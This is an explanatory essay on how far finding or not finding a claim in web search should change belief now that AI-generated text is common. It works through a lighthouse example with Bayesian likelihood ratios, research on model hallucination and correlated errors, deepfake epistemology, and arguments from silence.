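# Findability as a proxy for truth when search results contain AI-generated text

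## What a search can show, and why people rely on it

People often use findability as a proxy for truth: they search for a claim online and tend to believe it if it turns up and doubt it if it doesn't. A claim is findable if a reasonable search, by a stated person with stated tools, turns up a page or record that states it. An item that an index might list, such as a book, is findable if such a search turns it up. A search that finds the claim or item is a hit, and one that doesn't is a miss. The definition includes the person and the tools because an archivist with a newspaper database will find things that a tourist with a phone will not. People developed the habit of judging claims this way when humans wrote nearly everything on the web. AI systems now write a good deal of it, which affects how reliable the habit is.

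Suppose a guesthouse owner tells a guest that engineers moved the harbour lighthouse forty metres inland in 1911 because the cliff under it was crumbling. This sounds unlikely to her, so she types the name of the town and "lighthouse moved 1911" into her phone. Three pages come up. One is a forum thread asking whether the lighthouse story is true. Another is a travel blog that tells the story in a sentence. The third is a list of relocated buildings, which gives the year and the distance and cites an article in the county historical society's journal. She reads the titles and snippets, opens none of the pages, and decides that the owner was right.

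She has applied half of a rule, that a claim found in a search is probably true. If nothing had come up, she would have applied the other half, that a claim not found is probably false, and concluded that the owner was embellishing. Each half can fail on its own. The first fails when somebody has posted a fabricated story, and the second fails when only a parish newsletter recorded a real event.

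Many people check things in roughly this way. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings* (2025), which covers news audiences in 48 markets, 33% of respondents said they would use a search engine to check news they suspected was false. Slightly more named a news outlet they trust (38%) or an official source (35%). When the researchers probed further, they found that people who search mainly wanted the search engine to lead them to these same trusted sources. That is a better method than the woman's, if people really follow it. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* cautions that such answers are self-reported, and that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check.

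### What a search engine does

A search engine looks up a query in a stored record of part of the web. In its guide for site owners, Google describes three stages:

- Crawling: automated programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. No central registry of web pages exists, so Google has to keep discovering them.
- Indexing: Google analyses each page, groups it with pages of similar content, picks the most representative one of the group, and may store the result in a large database, the index.
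- Serving: when someone enters a query, Google searches the index for matching pages and puts them in order.

Pages drop out at every stage. Some site owners block crawlers, some pages sit behind a login, and Google leaves out some pages that it judges to be low quality. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any page. If the historical society keeps its journal in a members' archive, a search for the lighthouse could return nothing even though the article is real and correct. An index's coverage is how completely it holds the kind of thing someone is looking for. Without some idea of the coverage, a searcher can conclude little from failing to find something.

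The order of the results matters as much as which pages are stored, since few people read past the top of the list. Google weighs the words of the query, the relevance and usability of the page, the searcher's location and many other signals. The best known signal is PageRank, which treats links from other pages as an indicator of authority. Google says PageRank has changed a great deal since the company launched but is still part of its core ranking. Its reasoning is that links from prominent websites are "generally a good sign that the information is trustworthy."

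None of these signals tests whether a page is true. *How Google Fights Disinformation* (Google, 2019) states that Google's ranking system "does not identify the intent or factual accuracy" of content. A year later, Google explained that search engines often cannot tell from the words alone whether something is incorrect, so they rely on clues that tend to accompany reliability. This works well where good pages exist. A false page about a common illness, for example, has to outrank pages from hospitals and health agencies. But the index may hold only three pages about the lighthouse, in which case the top result is only the best of those three.

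Scholarly indexes, which researchers use to look up papers, work differently, as Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. An index collects a defined set of works, such as the articles in certain journals, and extracts their reference lists. It then tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches to give citation counts. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two open indexes, appear to show only references they can match. Google Scholar instead creates citation-only entries for some unmatched references. Such an entry has a title and perhaps an author and year, which Google Scholar has assembled from other papers' reference lists without having seen the work.

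Google Scholar has decent reasons for listing works that it has found only in citations. Many real works exist only in print, and some of Tay's blog posts have such entries because scholars have cited them. But a citation-only entry is evidence that somebody cited a work, which is weaker than evidence that the work exists. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, observes that many researchers assume a paper must exist if it appears in Google Scholar.

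### Language models and the answers above the results

A large language model is an AI system trained to continue text. It learns from a large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and can then produce fluent passages on any subject. AI-generated text is text that such a model wrote or substantially rewrote. Much of it is true, but it can also be false.

A plausible but false statement that a model produces without intent to deceive is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student guessing in a hard exam. Training models to score well on most of the tests developers use encourages bluffing, because those tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

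Search companies have tried to reduce the problem by having the AI system retrieve web pages before it writes an answer. The result is called a search-grounded answer, and it usually includes links to those pages. The most familiar examples are Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many results pages. According to Google, the system searches its ordinary index for the user's question, often along with several related queries that the model generates, and writes a response from the pages it finds. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that these summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to check important information in more than one place.

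People can easily mistake a summary like this for another source. If an AI Overview had told the woman that engineers moved the lighthouse in 1911, with links to the blog and the list, she would still have had only those two pages and a paraphrase of them. Many people now read the paraphrase first. *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults surveyed that February said they read the summaries at the top of search results.

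### Five things a hit may establish

"I found it online" can stand for any of five findings, which run from weakest to strongest:

1. The words appear somewhere.
2. Someone asserts the claim.
3. The source that they cite for it exists.
4. Independent sources agree on it.
5. The claim is true.

The forum thread shows the woman only that the words appear somewhere, because its author was asking the same question she was. (She can't be certain of even that from a results list, because Google matches concepts as well as words and can return a page that lacks some of the words in the query.) The travel blog and the list of moved buildings do assert the claim. The list also cites a journal article, but she has not looked for it. The citation could be a phantom reference, one to a work that does not exist, or the article could be real but about a different lighthouse.

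She has even less evidence that the sources are independent. The blogger may have read the list, or the author of the list may have read the blog, in which case one source only repeats the other. Even if she found the article and traced the blog to a separate newspaper report from 1911, both could still be wrong if the newspaper and the article had each relied on a public announcement of a move that the harbour board later cancelled. Her search showed only that someone asserts the claim, but she came away believing it was true.

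The results page makes this slide easy because it shows a question, an anecdote and a citation in the same format, so three entries can look like three sources confirming the claim. Opening the pages would reveal the difference in a minute or two, but people often don't open them. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. According to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to a results page without an AI summary and in 8% of visits to one with a summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. These figures cover Google searches in general, and people checking a claim may well click more. The summaries also may not have caused the whole gap, since the questions that trigger them may need less reading anyway. Still, the figures suggest that a large share of searches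 end on the results page, where a reader can establish little more than that someone asserts the claim.

Google built the shortcut into its Gemini chatbot, which in 2024 had a "double-check" button that ran the chatbot's statements through Google Search. A statement turned green if Search found content likely to be similar to it. Google explained that the accompanying link was not necessarily what Gemini had used to write the response. The green highlight meant that a similar statement existed on the web, but a user could easily take it to mean "correct".

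A search hit can still be good evidence for a claim. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the hit is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Why the rule worked, and what cheap text changes

For most of the web's history, finding a page that asserted a claim was quite good evidence that the claim was true, because asserting something in detail took work. A person who published the statement that engineers moved a particular lighthouse forty metres in 1911 had to know it or make it up. Making it up meant inventing a year, a distance and a reason that would seem plausible to anyone who knew the town, then finding somewhere to publish it. That was often about as much trouble as looking up the facts.

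Inventing a claim also required a motive. Google sorted people who deliberately spread falsehoods by whether they wanted money, political influence or amusement. All three groups need an audience, which draws them to subjects like elections, miracle cures and celebrities. They would gain very little by lying about a small harbour's lighthouse. So when an obscure and specific claim turned up, the writer had most likely read it or heard it from somebody, and a searcher could reasonably treat the detail as a sign of knowledge.

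This argument applies much better to invention than to error. An honest local historian can misread a date, and a good legend takes no effort to repeat. The rule had failures of both kinds long before AI, including phantom references, many of which Tay attributes to typing slips and careless copying. But the effort of writing did keep pure fabrication about dull subjects fairly rare.

Language models remove that effort. A model can write a page on the history of the town in seconds, and if it has no information about the lighthouse, it may supply a year anyway, without anyone intending to deceive. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Another gave a different title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three got both the title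 and the year wrong, but sounded as if they had looked them up. Kalai and colleagues write that such bluffs are often "overconfident and specific", so a guess can now easily have the precision that used to suggest knowledge.

The guesses cluster on obscure subjects, which makes matters worse for anyone checking a claim. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a model fresh from its initial training should hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and access to search helps when a good page exists, so this result doesn't estimate how often current products err. But the facts that appear once in a huge body of text are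 largely the ones for which a searcher finds only a few pages. People had little reason to invent claims about such facts, so the old rule was most useful there.

Because AI can generate text cheaply, it may also be worth publishing pages that would attract too few visitors, perhaps ten a year, to justify paying a writer. Google now tells site owners that making separate pages for every possible variation of a query, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses, violates its spam policy. Determining what share of the web such pages make up requires measurement. For phantom references, Tay notes that there are not yet good data on how much AI has raised the rate.

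AI-generated text can also make true statements easier to find. Somebody could use a model to summarize every article in the historical society's old journals and publish the summaries, provided they were accurate. If engineers really did move the lighthouse, a search could then turn up the move for the first time. A failed search would be stronger evidence against a claim than it used to be, at least on subjects covered this way.

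## Working out how much a search result should change a belief

To work out how far a search result should move her belief, a searcher needs to estimate the probability of a hit if the claim is true (s) and the probability of a hit if it is false (f). Doctors use the same two probabilities to interpret diagnostic tests. A test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients who test positive, corresponds to s, and its false positive rate, the share of healthy patients who test positive, corresponds to f.

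In the lighthouse example, s is the chance that the woman's search would turn up the story if engineers really did move the lighthouse, and f is the chance that the same search would turn up the story if nobody ever did. Both numbers depend on the searcher, the index and the query.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1, and a claim with a 50% chance has even odds.

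Before the search, the chance that the claim is true and the search will find it is P(true) × s. The chance that the claim is false and the search will find it anyway is P(false) × f. After a hit, only these two possibilities remain, so the new odds are one divided by the other:

odds after a hit = (P(true) × s) / (P(false) × f) = odds before × s/f

A true claim produces a miss with probability 1 − s and a false one with probability 1 − f, so by the same reasoning:

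odds after a miss = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

The multipliers s/f and (1 − s)/(1 − f) are the likelihood ratios of a hit and a miss. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003), so a hit supports a claim only if s is greater than f.

The starting odds matter too. Suppose the woman gave the owner's story a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A hit with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, but a hit with a ratio of 1.5 would raise them only to 27%. Her husband trusts the owner, so he would start with higher odds and still be more confident than her after the same hit. They could still agree on the likelihood ratio, which measures only what the search contributed.

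### Four cases

Suppose a searcher looks up 200 claims on a well-covered subject, half of them true, and that s is 0.9 and f is 0.1. The search finds 90 of the 100 true claims and 10 of the 100 false ones. Since 90 of the 100 hits are true, a hit should leave the searcher 90% confident in the claim. Only 10 of the 100 misses are true.

If f rises to 0.6, the search still finds 90 true claims but also finds 60 false ones, so a hit should make her only 60% confident that a claim is true (90 out of 150). The misses are 10 true claims and 40 false ones, so a miss should make her 20% confident.

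The table adds two cases for an obscure claim like the lighthouse story, with s at 0.3. Every row starts from even odds, and all the values of s and f are illustrative.

| Claim | s | f | A hit multiplies the odds by | Belief after a hit | A miss multiplies the odds by | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered, low f | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Well covered, high f | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.25 | 20% |
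| Obscure, low f | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% | 0.74 | 42% |
| Obscure, high f | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 1.4 | 58% |

A rise in f weakens the evidence from both hits and misses. Hits become less convincing because more false pages turn up. A miss counts against a claim because false claims go missing more often than true ones do, and that difference shrinks as false claims turn up more often. For the well-covered claim, though, the evidence from a hit weakens much more than the evidence from a miss. A hit multiplies the odds by 9 when f is 0.1 but only by 1.5 when f is 0.6, where a miss still divides them by 4. At that higher value, a searcher would learn more from not finding the claim than from finding it.

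Obscure claims are sensitive to quite small changes in f. If f rises only from 0.05 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a hit falls from 6 to 3, and belief after a hit drops from 86% to 75%. Belief after a miss barely changes, because a miss told the searcher so little to begin with. (Why so many true things are missing from searches is a separate problem.)

Where f exceeds s, a hit counts against the claim. This can happen without any AI. Many small roofing firms have no website, whereas a fraudster posing as a roofer may build one before contacting anyone. If 60% of genuine firms and 90% of fake ones have a site, finding the site cuts the odds that the firm is genuine by a third. Obscure claims are the most exposed to this reversal because their s is low, so f can exceed it more easily. The reversal applies only to the bare fact of a hit. If the woman opens the page and finds a scan of the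 1911 newspaper, the scan is new evidence with its own likelihood ratio. If a miss moves her from 50% to 58%, she is still not confident enough to start telling people about the lighthouse.

AI-generated text can also raise s, for instance when somebody publishes accurate summaries of old journals. If s for the obscure claim rose to 0.6 while f stayed at 0.05, a hit would give 92% and a miss 30%, so both halves of the rule would work better than before. If f also rose to 0.5, a hit would give 55% and a miss 44%. The woman would find far more stories about lighthouses than before, but finding one should barely change her belief.

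### Why f depends on where the claim came from

The value of f for the same story can vary greatly with how the story reached the searcher. If the guesthouse owner made it up on the spot, a web page could match it only by coincidence, so f is tiny. If he was repeating a local legend, other people have probably posted it too, so f is higher. If he read it on the travel blog that her search returned, the search would have found the blog whether or not the story was true, so s and f are both close to 1 and the hit has no value as evidence. The same holds for a claim taken from a search-grounded answer, since a search will probably return the pages the answer was based on.

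Like the owner's improvisation, a claim that a chatbot invents is unpublished when the chatbot produces it. But language models learn from much the same text, so two of them may well invent the same story independently, which two people rarely do. If a publisher used a similar model to write a page about the town, the page could contain the same invention and appear to confirm it.

Software offers fairly direct evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined the nonexistent packages, or "crates", that models refer to when writing Rust code. Many of the invented names recurred across different models, and a noticeable fraction closely resembled the names of real crates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often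 than the one time in three expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

It also doesn't help much if the chatbot and the publisher's model come from different families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge fixed sets of true and false claims. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false claims. Pairs from the same family both accepted 8.4% or 9.8%, depending on the method used to read the verdicts. These figures can't serve as estimates of f, because two models can more easily accept the same false claim written by somebody else than both invent it.

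The publisher's prompt may matter more than the model. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models programming requests that mentioned plausible but nonexistent software. The models fabricated answers to 94% of the requests involving nonexistent packages from npm, a collection of JavaScript code. Across the benchmark, the request predicted the outcome more than twice as well as the choice of model did. By analogy, a publisher who asks for "an article on how the lighthouse was moved" could get one from almost any model, even if it never was moved.

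Models are much less likely to invent some details twice. The models that guessed at the title of Kalai's dissertation, for example, gave different answers. Models seem most likely to converge on details that follow a pattern, such as a sensible name for a package or a crumbling cliff as the reason for moving a lighthouse. They are less likely to converge on an arbitrary number. So f should be lower for "forty metres in 1911" than for the general story, and searching for the exact details is a stricter test. But searching for them also lowers s, because a true account might give the distance in feet or date the move to 1912.

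### Mimic snakes and what they imply for text

The philosopher Don Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, worked out how a signal loses value as false positives rise. Deepfakes are realistic videos made with machine learning that tend to show people doing things they never did. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument through Fallis's comparison with snakes. A coral snake's colouring warns predators that it is venomous, but the colouring carries less information where harmless king snakes with similar colouring also live. The amount of information depends on how probable the colouring is if the snake is venomous compared with how probable it is if the snake is harmless, which is the comparison between s and f.

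In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, Matthews and Kidd retell Fallis's example of a video that shows a politician taking a bribe. Deepfakes make it more probable that such a video exists even if the politician is honest. Viewers can respond by suspending judgement about all videos, but Matthews and Kidd point out that they then lose true beliefs as well as false ones. A searcher who ignored every hit would also lose true beliefs, since even a hit with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is some evidence for a claim.

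The probability argument carries over to text unchanged, and Harris extends it to fake news and fake science. But video started with a very low f because a camera records what is in front of it, whereas little more than the effort of writing kept f low for text. The closest evidence on what happens when that effort disappears comes from job applications. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, which made the letters less informative to recruiters. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, also find that AI writing disrupts markets that had relied on the effort of writing as a signal of quality. However, in empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill answers that generative AI flattens such signals under some conditions and reveals skill more sharply under others. The parallel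 with search results is loose, because a cover letter is evidence of the writer's ability, while a web page about a lighthouse is evidence about the lighthouse.

Harris adds that only relevant and convincing fakes do damage. Most deepfakes are pornographic, and they do little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech. Likewise, a million AI-generated recipe pages don't change f for the lighthouse. The share of the web that AI systems wrote is therefore a poor estimate of f. Whether a fake is convincing also depends on the audience. A page that fools a tourist may not fool a local historian, which is one reason to specify who is searching.

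Harris argues that whether fakes undermine evidence depends on how likely they are to exist in the environment. He rejects the mere ability to produce fakes as the test, because photographs would then have stopped being evidence long ago. He also rejects counting only existing fakes, because that ignores how easily one could have been fooled. His standard fits f well, because f is a probability that a searcher estimates before she knows what is out there. It also explains why "an AI could have written that" is a weak objection to a page. An AI could have written any page, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely one was to write this page if the claim were false.

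Some critics of Fallis think the danger is smaller than he suggests. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may increase false positives but argue that the threat might be negligible. This could hold when s is high. With s at 0.9, doubling f from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the likelihood ratio but lowers belief after a hit only from 99% to 98%. Their argument is much less reassuring for obscure claims, where s is low and the same rise in f can lower belief more. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes are less worrying once we recognise the role of social norms in how people make and use recordings. Text has similar norms, such as editors' checks and printed corrections, but they are stronger in a newspaper archive than on the open web, so a searcher can lower f by choosing where to search.

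### Search engines as surrogate experts

Fallis's account covers the signal but not the tool that delivers it. Thomas Simpson, another philosopher, took up the tool in *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012). He argued that a search engine acts as a surrogate expert, because it directs people to sources as a knowledgeable friend might. De Villiers-Botha, in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, lists the five criteria that come out of his work and earlier work by Alvin Goldman:

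- Precision: the share of the returned pages that are relevant.
- Recall: the share of the relevant pages on the web that the engine returns.
- Timeliness: how quickly the searcher reaches a relevant page.
- Authority prioritisation: whether reliable pages rank above merely relevant ones.
- Objectivity: whether the order of the results is defensible. If every page about German philosophers came before every page about French ones, a searcher might conclude that France had produced none of importance.

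Better recall and timeliness raise s. Precision doesn't lower f, because a page with a false story about the lighthouse is still relevant to a query about it. Authority prioritisation can lower f, but only if the web contains something more reliable to rank first. A 2012 commentary on Simpson's article from the Institute of Network Cultures makes a related distinction between the failings of a search engine and the failings of the community whose pages it indexes. It concludes that a search engine can testify only that someone is considered a good informant.

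The comparison with an expert also fails when a claim is false. An expert on the town can reject a false story outright, but someone reading search results will find it contradicted only if somebody has published a rebuttal, and few people write rebuttals of stories about small lighthouses.

Simpson's main worry was personalisation, in which an engine ranks pages according to the searcher's past behaviour. He thought this made results less objective, but that Google otherwise had a commercial interest in serving its users well. De Villiers-Botha argues that he was too generous to Google, because advertising rewards an engine for showing people what they want, which may not be reliable. If she is right, s and f both vary from person to person in ways that searchers cannot see.

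### Searching with a tool whose workings are secret

In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, Miller and Record (2013) cite the writer Eli Pariser, who asked two similar friends to search for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One friend's first page of results had links about the spill, while the other's had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. Neither could have known what the engine had left out. Miller and Record argue that a belief formed from such results is less justified than it would be if the searcher knew how the filtering worked or had consulted other sources.

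In their view, a justified belief is one that a person has formed responsibly, by doing what she practicably can to find out the truth. They distinguish three ways to fall short:

1. She fails to make inquiries that she ought to have made.
2. She makes them, but the evidence does not support the claim.
3. The inquiry that she needs is technologically impossible.

An ordinary user cannot inspect Google's ranking system, but Miller and Record note that she can usually compensate by consulting a newspaper or another independent source. Because this is fairly easy, skipping it normally counts as the first failure, even though being unable to inspect the ranking looks like the third. By that standard, the woman's belief about the lighthouse was unjustified even if the story was true, since she could have opened the pages and looked for the journal article.

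Not everyone accepts this. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, and that any duty to gather more is moral or prudential. De Villiers-Botha thinks that ordinary users are often not to blame for false beliefs they get from Google, because they have no good way to know that its results need checking. The dispute is mostly about how to judge the searcher, and how much a hit should change her belief depends on s and f whether or not she is to blame for misjudging them.

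Miller and Record's remedy now has a weakness. An additional source helps only if it would not repeat the same fabrication, and a second website may have used a similar model. As a fallback, they allow that evidence too weak to justify outright belief can still adjust a person's degree of belief, which suits the approach taken here.

### The objection that nobody knows s and f

This arithmetic needs numbers that no searcher has. Google doesn't publish the chance that a false story about a lighthouse will turn up in a search, and would have trouble calculating it. A deeper problem is that "searching online" is too broad a method to have a single reliability, since it includes looking up both the boiling point of water and a stranger's war record.

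Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman gave its main statement in 1998. They were criticising reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, and each type has its own reliability. In the example from PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, the belief that one is looking at a computer comes from visual perception, from visual perception under favourable conditions, and from visual perception under those conditions at this place and time. The woman's check was likewise an online search, a search about local history, a search about a story she had heard from a hotelier, and a search about this lighthouse on that evening. The last description fits only one event, so its success rate must be 0% or 100%.

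Conee and Feldman insist that a solution to the generality problem must be principled, since otherwise anyone can choose types case by case to get the verdict they want. Likewise, if the woman wants to believe the story, she can decide after searching that her search belonged to a class with a good track record, such as searches that turn up a journal citation. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification faces the generality problem, but Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*.

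A searcher doesn't need a theory of justification to choose a class. She can choose it before she searches, based on the kind of subject, where the claim came from, the index and the wording of the query, all of which she can already see. The class should be narrow enough that s and f don't vary wildly within it, and broad enough to contain other cases she could learn from. Rough ranges for s and f will then often do. Suppose she starts from even odds, and that for well-covered claims from a human source, s is between 0.8 and 0.95 and f is between 0.05 and 0.2. After a hit, the probability that the claim is true is between 80% and 95%. If s is between 0.1 and 0.4 and f is between 0.3 and 0.6 for obscure claims from a chatbot, the probability after a hit is between 14% and 57%. These two probability ranges don't overlap, so she can tell which hit deserves more trust without knowing s or f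 precisely for either class.

She could test the guesses. To estimate s for her lighthouse, she could take twenty comparable events from a printed local history and search for each. If she found six, s would be around 0.3, though with such a small sample it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5. Estimating f takes more care, because the false claims have to come from the same kind of source as the claim she is checking. If she made up twenty lighthouse stories herself, she would probably find none of them and conclude that f was close to zero. If she used twenty false stories from a chatbot, her estimate might be much higher.

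Rough values are least useful when s and f are close together. In the range for obscure chatbot claims, a hit could count slightly for the claim or heavily against it, and you can't tell which from the results page. In that case it is sensible to give the hit no weight and look for the journal article.

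## Judging a search that finds nothing

The woman looks for the journal article and can't find it, then searches for any other record of the lighthouse's move and finds nothing. How far this should lower her belief depends mostly on s, the chance that she would have found something if engineers really had moved it. For a hit, four things all have to be true:

- Somebody recorded the move.
- The record survived.
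- The index she searched holds the record.
- Her search would pick it out of the index.

If she puts these at 95%, 90%, 40% and 85%, each assuming the ones before it, they multiply to an s of about 0.29. With f at 0.05, a miss would lower her probability only from 50% to about 43%, even though three of her four figures are high. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so the quickest way to judge a miss is to look for the lowest of the four.

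### The argument from silence

Historians make an argument from silence when they treat a source's failure to mention an event as evidence that it never happened. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* gives a Victorian example. The early church historian Eusebius had read the writings of a bishop called Papias, which are now lost. The critic Walter Cassels noted that Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to the Gospels of Luke or John. Cassels concluded that Papias did not know these gospels, and therefore that they either did not exist in his day or did not yet have authority.

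Milstead assesses this with a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. McGrew estimates the probability that an author would have noticed the event if it happened, that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record would have survived and become known to historians. The product of the three is roughly the probability that historians would have the evidence if the event happened. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%.

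Cassels needed six such probabilities, because both Papias and Eusebius had to notice the gospels' standing and record it, and both records had to survive. If each probability is 0.95, the silence is about as strong evidence as in McGrew's first case. If each is 0.6, the silence moves the probability from 50% to about 51%. Similarly, when an AI agent searches for someone and finds nothing, the index may lack the record or the agent may have overlooked it.

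McGrew's product is a lower limit, since somebody else might also have recorded the event. If three newspapers each had an independent 0.29 chance of giving the woman a hit, her s would be 0.64. But all three might be missing for the same reason, for example because the county library never had the money to scan them.

McGrew also assumes that an event that never happened leaves almost no record, so f is close to zero. That is often reasonable for ancient history but much less so for the web. If f were 0.5 in his first case, the probability that the event did not happen would rise to only 65% after silence.

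Logic textbooks tend to treat arguments from a lack of evidence as fallacies. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Measuring how weak an argument is is harder, and the philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, thought that historians would have to "continue to rely on their hunches". A searcher is better off than Lange's historians because she can test an index by looking for things she knows exist.

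### "I would have heard about it by now"

People also infer that something has not happened because they have not heard about it, without searching at all. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it by now. Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut". It works for the Eiffel Tower, because anyone who has not heard that it collapsed can safely assume it is still standing. His friend was wrong because the fall in poverty had received relatively little news coverage.

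Goldberg's academic work spells out what the shortcut requires. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out his conditions using an office worker in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and dismisses it. Leaving aside a technical condition that excludes lucky guesses, she knows that it is false if:

1. some source exists that would report such a thing;
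2. that source reliably uncovers and publishes news of this kind;
3. it has had enough time to do so;
4. she has not come across a report;
5. she would have come across a report if there had been one.

The same paper contrasts her with a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s. He hears that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason, and he rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example the claim is true, but racial injustice has made the city's news sources unreliable on this subject. He may feel as well informed as the office worker does.

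Searching helps mainly with the last of Goldberg's conditions, because someone who searches is more likely to come across a report than someone who waits for news, but it can't find a report that nobody wrote. Goldberg observes that many people still expect the local coverage that existed before the number of local news outlets fell steeply. So s may be lower than people expect for recent events in a small town, for reasons unrelated to AI.

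### When an absence settles the question

A missing entry sometimes settles a question. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave the standard account of when it can in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). He uses the example of an airline database. If it has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, he concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under this closed-world assumption, as he called it, anything neither listed in the database nor derivable from it counts as false. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open.

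The closed-world assumption saves a lot of space. For example, an airline can list the routes it flies and leave out the far larger number it doesn't. But Reiter stresses that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented" and shows that it can produce contradictions when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose photographs from January 1911 and December 1912 show the lighthouse in different places. Engineers must have moved it in 1911 or 1912, but if the woman finds no page giving either year and treats whatever she can't find as false, she will reject both.

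On the open web, the premise that usually fails is that the index covers the relevant records. A harbour board very probably did record moving a lighthouse, and its minutes may well have survived, but nobody is responsible for getting every such record into Google's index. An airline can check its own list of flights for gaps, but someone searching the web can't tell from a results page what the index lacks.

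Some sources on the web list nearly everything they cover, such as a register of licensed doctors or a journal's own contents pages. If a list of moved buildings cites an article in volume 12 of a historical society's journal, and the journal's complete contents page for that volume has no such article, the citation is almost certainly wrong. A failed Google search for the same title would be much weaker evidence.

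### Why true things are missing

Material that nobody has digitised is the hardest gap to get around. If the only account of the move is in the harbour board's handwritten minutes, no search terms will find it, and the woman would have to write to whoever keeps them. A paywall is less of an obstacle because publishers often put titles and abstracts outside it, so a searcher can confirm that an article exists even if she can't read it.

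Finding a record in another language requires a query in that language, and sometimes more. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) tests AI search agents on hard-to-find public information from Korean contexts, using questions meant to be difficult to answer through direct search. An agent has to form useful queries, pick out the relevant results and combine information from several of them. A single translated query could easily miss such information, even though it is online.

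A search can also miss a real work that is online under a different title. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models. For 57 doubtful references, the closest record had the same authors but a different title, and 54 of these references were real. Authors sometimes rename a paper after posting a first version, so it helps to search by author as well as by title. İlter also found 19 real works that were missing from every index he queried automatically. Such indexes often lack workshop papers, theses and technical reports.

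Pages also disappear. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. İlter cites a 2014 study by Klein and colleagues, which found that one in five scholarly articles suffered from reference rot, meaning that their links no longer led to the cited content. A claim that was findable when somebody wrote it down may not be findable now, so a dead link in an old citation is weak evidence of fabrication. A web archive may have a copy of the missing page.

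### Whether better search agents raise s

Some facts are in the index, but hardly anyone can think of a query that leads to them. In 2025, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built a test called BrowseComp from such facts. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human trainers wrote 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. The trainers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them.

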